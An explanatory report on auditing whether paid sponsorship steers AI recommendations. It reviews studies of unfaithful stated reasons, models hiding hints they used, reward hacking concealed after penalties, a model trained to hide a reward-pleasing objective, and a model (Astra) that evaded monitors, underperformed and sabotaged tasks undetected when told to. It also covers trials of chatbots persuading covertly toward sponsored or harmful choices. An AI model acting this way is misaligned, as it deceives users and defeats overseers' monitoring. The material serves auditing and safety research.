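Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* that the ad described the drug but didn't ask the model to recommend it. The ad's effect on the models' choices varied greatly between developers. It was more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% of choices to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure. The models were the versions available in February 2026, so the figures may not apply to later versions.

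The ads didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clinically inferior drugs. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* concludes that models are vulnerable when choosing among acceptable treatments. A doctor who checked only whether each answer was medically sound would therefore miss most of the influence. The models' stated confidence didn't change either, so she couldn't have used it as a warning sign.

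The models usually did not mention the ad. In a subset of free-text answers, 29.9% acknowledged it, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### A test of faithfulness

A stated reason is faithful if it names the factors that in fact changed the output. The usual test has four steps.

1. The auditor runs the same request many times with and without a factor, such as an ad, and asks for a recommendation with reasons.
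2. She keeps the runs in which the factor changed the choice.
3. She counts how often the reasons in those runs name the factor as a cause.
4. She repeats the test with a factor that has no effect, and counts how often the agent blames it anyway.

In the third step, the auditor must check whether the agent describes an ad's role correctly, which a search for the word "advertisement" can't show. If an agent writes that it noticed an ad and ignored it, but the ad changed the choice, the auditor should count that statement as unfaithful. The fourth step catches an agent that lists every possible influence to be safe. Such an agent would get a perfect score on the third step, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell a real cause from an irrelevant one.

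The second step is the hardest because a model's choices vary between runs. When the auditor sees a model choose the advertised drug, she can't tell whether it would have chosen the same drug in that run without the ad. She can only estimate the share of such choices that the ad caused:

a = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate at which the model chooses the advertised drug when the ad is shown, and p₀ is the rate when it isn't. The formula assumes that the ad never turns the model away from the drug it promotes. With Omar and colleagues' averages, a is (47.6 − 35) / 47.6, or about 26%. In the other 74% of cases where the models chose the advertised drug with the ad shown, they would have chosen it without the ad, so they could leave the ad out of their stated reasons without hiding a cause.

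This makes the 29.9% figure difficult to interpret. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) seems to suggest that it covers only answers that chose the advertised drug. If so, and if the ad influenced those answers as much as it did in the main experiment, models could score about 30% either by naming the ad every time it affected their choice and rarely otherwise, or by naming it only when it made no difference. The figure shows that the models usually didn't tell readers about the ad, but it doesn't show how often they concealed an ad that had affected their choice.

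The results for individual models show the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the ad most often, yet the ad had no clear effect on its choices in the main experiment. It may have mentioned the ad to caution the reader. An auditor who ranked models by how often they acknowledge advertising would be measuring disclosure, which is useful to readers, but wouldn't learn which explanations were faithful.

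Sometimes the averages are still enough to show that the agent's stated reasons are unfaithful. In the invented test of the partner airline, the agent recommended Northline in 62% of runs with the line in the system prompt and 35% without it, so the line caused 27/62, or 44%, of the Northline recommendations in the runs that included it. Suppose the agent names the partnership as a reason in 20% of those Northline recommendations. Even if the line caused every recommendation in that 20%, the agent named the partnership in only 0.20/0.44, or 46%, of the recommendations the line caused. The agent must have left the partnership out of its stated reasons for more than half of them.

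Cases with a complete reversal are simpler to audit. When a model never chooses a drug without the ad and always chooses it with the ad, the ad caused every one of those choices, and the auditor can measure the faithfulness rate directly. Such cases are rare and may not be typical, so she should report them separately.

### Reasons that are true of the product

A model that recommends dapagliflozin can explain that the drug lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure. That is true, and a doctor would accept it as a reason. But it was just as true in the runs without the ad, when the same model never chose the drug, so it can't by itself explain why the choices differ.

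A model can most easily give accurate reasons that aren't its real ones when several options are good. For example, if four drugs are acceptable and each has real advantages, the model can accurately defend whichever one it picks. Checking the facts in its explanation can show an auditor that the drug deserves consideration, but not why the model preferred it to the other three.

People also give reasons for their choices that aren't the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and about 12% chose the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position unprompted, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected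 their choice. They weren't lying, since they had no way of noticing the effect. An agent's false explanation likewise doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive.

An auditor who doesn't know what the hidden factor might be can test the stated reason itself. Suppose an agent says it chose Northline because the flight lands before Lakeshore's. She swaps the two arrival times and reruns the request. If the agent still recommends Northline, and now cites the longer layover or the better seats, arrival time didn't decide the choice. If it switches to Lakeshore, arrival time was at least part of the cause. She should do this with several stated reasons, because an agent with two sufficient reasons won't change its recommendation when she removes only one.

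An ad can also influence a choice by supplying the reasons an agent gives for it. Omar and colleagues found that free-text answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The models may have weighed those claims as evidence. If so, the claims did contribute to the decision, and the explanation is incomplete rather than false, because it omits that they came from a seller. The gap is weak evidence for this, however, since any answer that recommends a drug will mention more of its advantages than an answer that recommends something else. A better comparison would be with answers that chose the same drug when the model hadn't seen the ad.

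### What the reasoning text shows

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. A model can use this reasoning to reach its answer, which may make the chain of thought more reliable than an explanation written afterwards. But the model can also settle on an answer early and write reasoning that leads to it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasons are the real ones in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The researchers put several worked examples before each multiple-choice question. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models justified the wrong answers with arguments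 about the question. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

Those models had received no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that had. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A), or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

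Chen and colleagues also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. With n options, p is the probability that the model switches to the hinted answer and q is the probability that it switches to some other new answer. The corrected rate is

corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) × p))

Suppose a question has four options, and after a hint is added, a model switches to the hinted answer 30% of the time and to one of the two remaining answers 10% of the time. Random switches to each of those two happen about 5% of the time, so they probably also account for 5 of the 30 points for the hinted answer. That leaves 25 of the 30 points, or 5/6 of the switches, attributable to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of switches to the hinted answer, dividing by 5/6 gives a corrected rate of 30%. Auditors can use the same correction for product recommendations if the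 agent chooses from a fixed list, though an agent with strong favourites won't spread its random switches evenly.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for choosing answers that matched a planted hint, even when those answers were wrong. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This is a closer parallel to a commercial agent that a developer rewards for bookings, which could learn to favour options that lead to bookings without writing that it does so.

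#### When reasoning text is more reliable

A model could easily use the hints in these tests, such as a professor's answer, without writing out any reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the results are different when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down its steps. In their experiments, models doing such tasks struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning and looks for misbehaviour.

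Choosing between two flights is easy, so this argument offers little reassurance about ordinary recommendations. An agent that has to compare forty hotels across six requirements may need to write its comparison down, which gives the auditor a better chance of seeing where the sponsor influenced the choice. She should still confirm any cause she finds by removing it and running the request again.

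Penalising an agent for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied coding models that cheated on tests and often wrote in their chains of thought that they planned to. When the researchers trained a model with a penalty for stating such plans, it learned to cheat without stating them. An operator that penalises an agent for writing "Northline is our partner" in its reasoning may likewise get an agent that stops writing this but makes the same recommendations.

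#### Looking for reasons that never appear

The tests described so far require the auditor to already suspect that a particular feature affects decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such features. A language model reads a set of cases, such as job applications, and suggests features that might affect decisions. The software then writes versions of each case with more or less of a feature and compares the resulting decisions. It starts with small samples and drops features that seem to have no effect. It reports a feature only if it changes decisions by a statistically significant amount and the audited model's reasoning doesn't cite it as a justification.

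In cases about hiring, loans and university admissions, the method confirmed known biases about gender and race. It also found biases that the researchers hadn't specified, such as ones about fluency in Spanish and how formally an applicant writes. An auditor could apply the same procedure to hotel listings, though the software can only find features that its first step proposes. A rewritten listing may also change more than the intended feature, so she should read a sample of the pairs.

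### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if a reader can detect from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this by multiplying two rates, the share of problem cases that a monitor catches and the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. In some of their tests, as in the hint experiments, the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether an inserted factor affected the answer.

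In July 2025, researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, argued that monitoring a model's chain of thought was valuable but "fragile" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*). About fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report as describing a "substantial decrease" at most output lengths.

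The most serious failures occurred when OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could then deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. But monitorability also fell in tests where nobody encouraged evasion, according to excerpts from OpenAI's report in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Those tests are more relevant to an auditor of recommendations, since a travel agent's model may omit the sponsor without being told to hide it.

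OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and found no sign that it hides messages inside unrelated text. The company infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is more reassuring about an AI system planning something complicated than it is for auditing a hotel recommendation, which probably needs little reasoning. However, OpenAI's overview gives no results for shopping or advertising.

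Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so a model can do more work between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they said it didn't necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

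OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Auditors of consumer products have always needed them, because apps such as ChatGPT typically show users a summary of the reasoning rather than the full text. The summary can leave out a sponsor mentioned in the full text, and an auditor with access only to the app can't tell whether that happened.

### Asking an agent for its weights

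Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes describe how they make decisions. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on examples of choices between two options such as flats, loans or holidays. They generated each choice from a hidden set of weights. Each attribute, such as how much natural light a flat gets, had its own weight, much as price and rating did in the analysis of the ACES mock shop.

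The researchers drew the weights at random so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. One rule might give a flat's quiet surroundings a large positive weight, and another might give them a negative one. The training examples contained only the options and the choices, not the weights. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared their answers with the weights that their choices revealed.

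The correlation between the reported and real weights was about 0.5 for both models, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. After the researchers trained the models to report accurately on some kinds of decision, the correlation on other kinds rose to about 0.75. The reports also became more accurate for preferences the models had before the experiment.

A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the real weights (0.5²), and 0.75 means a little over half. Such reports are far better than guessing, but too inaccurate to settle whether a particular recommendation depended on price or on brand. Correlation also ignores scale, so an agent that reported every weight at a tenth of its true size would score a perfect 1 while understating how strongly it favours a brand.

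Another 2025 experiment supports the basic finding. Jan Betley and other researchers trained models to prefer risky gambles, again without describing the preference in the examples, and the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. But Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such self-knowledge when they asked 21 open models about grammar. A model's statements about which sentences were acceptable predicted its own behaviour no better than a very similar model's. Its answers may have come from general knowledge about language rather than access to its own workings.

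These findings are consistent with the low rates in the hint experiments because the tasks differ. Plunkett and colleagues asked about a stable tendency that training had built over many examples, and the relevant attributes were ordinary features of a flat or a loan. Chen and colleagues checked whether models admitted that one specific hint had changed one answer. A model might be able to report that it generally favors low prices and still fail to mention that an ad changed its choice of drug.

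An auditor can check whether an agent's reports are accurate enough to use. The ACES experiments estimated how much weight agents give to price, rating, position and the sponsored tag. She could ask the same agents, in a fresh conversation, how much each of these affects their choices, and compare their answers with the estimates. If an agent reported its price weight accurately but said the first row had no effect, she could use its reports about price but not about position. She should also ask another model to guess the agent's weights. If those guesses are equally accurate, the agent's reports may be no more than a sensible guess about how shopping agents behave.

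### Looking inside the model

An auditor with a model's weights can examine its internal activity instead of its words. As a model reads and writes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these activations that correspond to ideas, such as "this text is an advertisement".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one the network had used.

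The researchers also gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a user's suggested answer. They found that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to choose an intermediate step that would lead to it. The written steps looked like ordinary working. Interpretability is useful to auditors mainly because it can reveal that a reason came after the conclusion, even when the text doesn't show this.

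Finding an idea in the activations doesn't show that it affected the choice. A model that has read "Northline is our partner" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, whether or not it uses it. The auditor therefore needs to intervene, for instance by removing the pattern:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction that represents sponsorship (scaled to length 1), and h · v measures how strongly that direction is present. Subtracting the part of h that lies along v leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. If the agent recommends Northline in 62% of runs before this change and 35% after it, and 35% is also the rate without the partner line, the influence depended on that direction. If the rate stays at 62%, either sponsorship didn't matter or the auditor has the wrong direction.

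The closest published example is a 2025 hiring study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks. They asked models to screen job applicants and added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Some models then offered interviews to Black applicants more often than white ones and to women more often than men, with gaps of up to 12%, but this bias did not show in their stated reasoning. In models whose weights they could edit, the researchers found the directions associated with race and gender and removed their effect, which usually reduced the gap to below 1%. The same method should in principle work for bias towards sponsors, but race and gender are easy to vary and label, and a developer's commercial interest may not correspond to a single direction.

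#### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes how Anthropic also tested whether auditors could find a purpose that a model was hiding. The researchers taught a model about 52 supposed quirks in the systems that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit quirks it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the scoring systems.

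Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands or millions of simpler features that people can search and label. But they could also search the training documents, which described the quirks openly, so their success doesn't show how well interpretability works on its own.

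In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied what distinguishes the internal representations that a model can put into words from those it can't. If a payment affects a recommendation through a representation that the model can verbalise, better training might get the model to disclose it. Otherwise, asking the model will never be enough, however honest it is.

Neither Anthropic's exercise nor Gurnee and colleagues' work has shown why a deployed assistant recommended a particular flight or drug. In the exercise, the researchers knew there was an objective to find and had made it distinctive by training the model on it heavily. A commercial bias may be much weaker. It could come from thousands of unrelated web pages, or exist only while a particular line is in the system prompt. The exercise also didn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none,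 which would matter a great deal to a company accused of steering users.

The other limit is access, since most outside auditors have only as much as the fourth team had. A developer could run the sponsorship test on its own model while an independent auditor supervises, choosing the requests and keeping some of them secret until the day of the test. Even then, the auditor should compare the result with the ordinary test that removes the partner line from the prompt. If removing the line changes the recommendation but removing the internal direction doesn't, the behavioural result still holds, but the explanation of the mechanism needs more work.

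## Measuring the effect on people

An auditor can use prompts, logs and activations to show that a payment changed what an agent recommends, but not that anyone followed the recommendation. To learn whether people followed it, she needs to run a trial, randomly assigning people to different versions of the agent and recording what they do.

The trial should record what people choose, whether they noticed the influence, and whether they stand by their choice once they know about it. These should be recorded separately, because a traveller may notice a sales pitch and still give in to it, or may be swayed without noticing and have no regrets when she finds out. Asking about bias makes people suspicious, so the auditor should record the choice first, then ask about bias, and only then explain what the agent did.

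### A bookshop with a persuasive assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured all three. In January and February 2026 they recruited 2,012 American eBook readers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant picked one book to receive afterwards from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time.

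One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the chatbot's searches returned five books, one of them sponsored. In the "chat placement" group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the "active persuasion" group, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The fourth group faced the same persuasion, but saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the fifth group, the chatbot was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

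| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book, before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, 33.0% |

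Position had little effect on these shoppers, although it strongly affected the AI agents in the ACES mock shop. The difference between chat placement and search placement could be chance. Active persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. If persuasion never discouraged anyone from choosing a sponsored book, it accounts for 34.4/61.2, or 56%, of the sponsored choices in that group.

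The labels and warning lowered the rate at which people chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but this could be due to chance. The 95% interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Most people still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning, though the trial can't rule out that labels help a fair number of people. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions in February and the other three in January, so comparisons between months are slightly less reliable than comparisons within one.

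Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. People chose sponsored options about a third less often than with open persuasion, but the rate was still 13.9 points higher than with chat placement.

#### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the tactics used in the book descriptions from the persuasive conversations, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Under active persuasion, exaggerated praise appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Descriptions of the other books were 55 points more likely to include a caveat or warning and 42 points more likely to be flat and minimal. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and appeared 3 points more often for sponsored books.

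Warnings about other books were most closely associated with readers choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the other books, then by links between the sponsored book and the reader's tastes. The models chose their tactics in response to each reader, so these associations don't prove that the tactics caused the choices. The models used praise almost every time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it mattered. Still, an auditor who examines only what an agent writes about the sponsor's product could miss much of the persuasion.

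#### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and those who had were asked which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Someone who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%, and someone who reports no bias scores zero.

The low scores come mainly from people who reported nothing. Among those in the active persuasion group who did report bias, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. In the two groups without persuasion, about one person in ten also reported bias, but their guesses about which books were sponsored were little better than chance. The 14.6% rate of reported bias under concealed persuasion can't be reliably distinguished from the rate in those two groups. An auditor needs a group without persuasion for comparison, because otherwise she might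 count ordinary suspicion as detection.

These figures cover everyone in a group, including people who resisted the persuasion, so they give only a minimum for how many people were swayed without being aware of it. Active persuasion swayed at least 34.4% of its group, compared with chat placement, but only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if everyone who reported bias was swayed, about 12% of the group must have been swayed without reporting it. The real figure is probably higher, since some people who noticed the pitch will have rejected it.

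In the labelled group, 60% of people reported no bias despite the warning and the labels. Some may have overlooked the labels, and others may have decided that openly labelled promotion isn't bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by asking people which products were advertisements and, in a separate question, whether the agent had pushed any of them.

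#### The book or a dollar

To measure how much people valued their choice, the researchers let each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. They had tried $2 in a pilot, and nearly everyone took it. At $1, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search.

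Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced real conviction. People kept the books the chatbot had steered them towards about as often as people in the other groups kept theirs, and most who kept a book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship.

The 5 points may be less reassuring than they seem, because they are a share of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people in the active persuasion group who had kept their book, 26 (17%) gave it up after the debriefing, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group. These figures also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book. If all 26 had chosen sponsored books, and people in the group kept sponsored books at the same rate as books overall, about 28% of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up after the debriefing.

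Both readings assume that the choice between the book and $1 is a good test of endorsement, which is doubtful. A reader may realise that another book would have suited her better and still prefer the one she has to $1. Letting her swap it for any other book in the catalogue would be more informative. Some people may also have given up a book they liked because the deception annoyed them. Even chat placement, which involved no persuasion, led to a fall of 3.2 points, and the difference between that and 5 points could be due to chance. Part of the reaction may be to learning that a chatbot had sponsors.

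An operator would not have learned about any of this from satisfaction scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the overall experience 4.16 on average with both chat placement and active persuasion, compared with 3.85 for search.

### Ads in answers, harmful options and hiring

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, put ads into a chatbot's answers to everyday requests, such as writing a story or planning meals, whereas the bookshop's visitors had come to choose a product. The chatbot inferred each person's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and worked it into the text. The 179 participants saw either no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. They typically sent about 20 messages, and the chatbot mentioned advertised products an average of about eight times per conversation.

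Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people who saw ads noticed products or brands in the answers, depending on the version, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt that the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them.

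In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the researchers revealed the advertising, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive. The experiment measured opinions rather than purchases, so it can't show that the ads sold anything. But it shows that asking people about the answers before telling them about the ads would give an auditor the opposite result from asking afterwards.

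A separate test gives a reason not to replace these people with an AI judge. GPT-4o compared answers from a smaller model with and without the advertising system, and scored the answers produced with the system lower in every category. Human users and the AI judge disagreed about which answers were better, though the comparison is rough because the test used different requests from the experiment.

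#### When the agent pushes a bad option

Since the sponsored books were no worse than the others, following the chatbot's advice did readers little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would also follow an agent towards something harmful. The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than needed or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent.

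A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Moved to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. More than a quarter of purchase decisions were harmful even with the neutral agent, so manipulation doesn't explain all of them.

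The psychological tactics didn't increase the number of harmful choices, and they may have made people more likely to suspect the agent. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent given the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent given only the hidden aim. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Most people still called both agents helpful.

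Participants had no money at stake and the problems weren't their own, which may have made them more willing to accept bad advice. They kept their original good choice more often in the emotional scenarios than in the purchase scenarios. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their intuition in emotional situations.

#### When the choice affects someone else

*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace advice, cites a hiring experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People without AI selected candidates from different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, so it probably overstates how closely people usually followed the AI.

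An agent can influence one person's choice in a way that harms someone else. A recruiter may stand by her decision after learning that the AI was biased, but that doesn't help the candidate she rejected. In such cases the auditor has to measure both the effect on candidates and whether the recruiter still endorses her decision.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Counting manipulative phrases in an agent's answers would be much cheaper than running trials on people, but it could replace those trials only if agents that used more of the phrases also changed more minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

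The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's deliberation, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is a bad result for the person, which occurs only if the attempt works and the change is against her interests.

Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two invented food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, had at least five exchanges with the model, and rated their view again. The researchers then gave them chances to act on that view, for example by signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. As in the bookshop, people believed these choices were real.

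Both versions of the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. One had instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other had no such instructions and was told not to deceive people or invent information. Instead of talking to a model, a control group read cards that argued for one side.

#### Counting manipulative tactics

As a proxy for process harm, Akbulut and colleagues counted uses of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They used a language model to detect these tactics in the conversations about public policy, the only subject on which they had checked its judgements against people's. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version.

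The share of conversations containing a tactic is higher than the share of responses containing one. If 8.8% of responses contained a tactic and they occurred independently, the chance that at least one of five responses would contain a tactic is 1 − 0.912⁵, or about 37%. The true share of five-response conversations is probably lower, because manipulative responses tend to cluster. The 8.8% figure is also not an estimate for everyday use of Gemini, since even this version had a covert goal.

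#### Measuring changed minds

For outcome harm, the researchers compared how often people in each group moved towards the model's goal or acted on it. They reported the results as odds ratios:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of people who changed after talking to the model, and p₀ is the share who changed after reading the cards. If 40% changed with the model and 25% with the cards, the odds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, and the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model had the same effect as the cards.

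On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did and got more people to sign petitions, with no detectable difference between the versions. On investments, both strongly affected beliefs and what people did with their bonus, and the version told to manipulate did better than the other only at strengthening views people already leaned towards. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences, while the other version strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

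On public policy, more than three times as many manipulative responses brought no detectable gain. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other people or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to guilt only after someone has started to resist, which would make guilt look ineffective whatever its actual effect.

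Sabour and colleagues also found that manipulative tactics added little to the influence of an agent that already had a hidden aim. The bookshop trial suggests one explanation. A flat description of the alternatives was among the best predictors that people would choose the sponsored option, and none of the eight tactics covers that. An auditor should still report manipulative wording, because it may wrong people even when it doesn't influence them, but she can't use it to predict how many people an agent will influence.

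The outcome measure is rough because it counts everyone who moved towards the model's goal, including those who heard a good argument, and some of the changes may have been in people's interests. The control group also read one-sided material, so the odds ratios measure what a conversation adds to that material. To isolate the effect of the covert goal, the trial would have needed another group that talked to Gemini without one, like the group that talked to Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent.

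Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of the 24 pairwise comparisons. An auditor should therefore be careful about applying the results of the American bookshop trial in other countries.

### Evidence from real conversations

In a trial, the researchers decide what the agent tries to achieve. To see what happens when researchers don't set the agent's goal, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop reflecting their own values, or their actions go against those values.

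One conversation rarely shows what a person values or what she does next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured each conversation's potential to disempower someone. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential from "none" to "severe", and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels. For example, if someone with vague symptoms thinks she has a rare disease, the rating is "none" when Claude explains that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" when Claude confirms her diagnosis without caveats.

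Anthropic reports severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (roughly 1,150 in the sample), value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 (roughly 710) and actions in about 1 in 6,000 (roughly 250). Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The rates varied widely by subject, from about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle to 1.2% for business and finance and nearly zero for software.

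Typically, people asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude sometimes labelled a partner "toxic" or wrote a complete message for the user to send. Unlike in steering by a sponsor, nobody had instructed Claude to promote anything, and Anthropic emphasises that users handed over these decisions voluntarily.

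#### Ratings before and after acting

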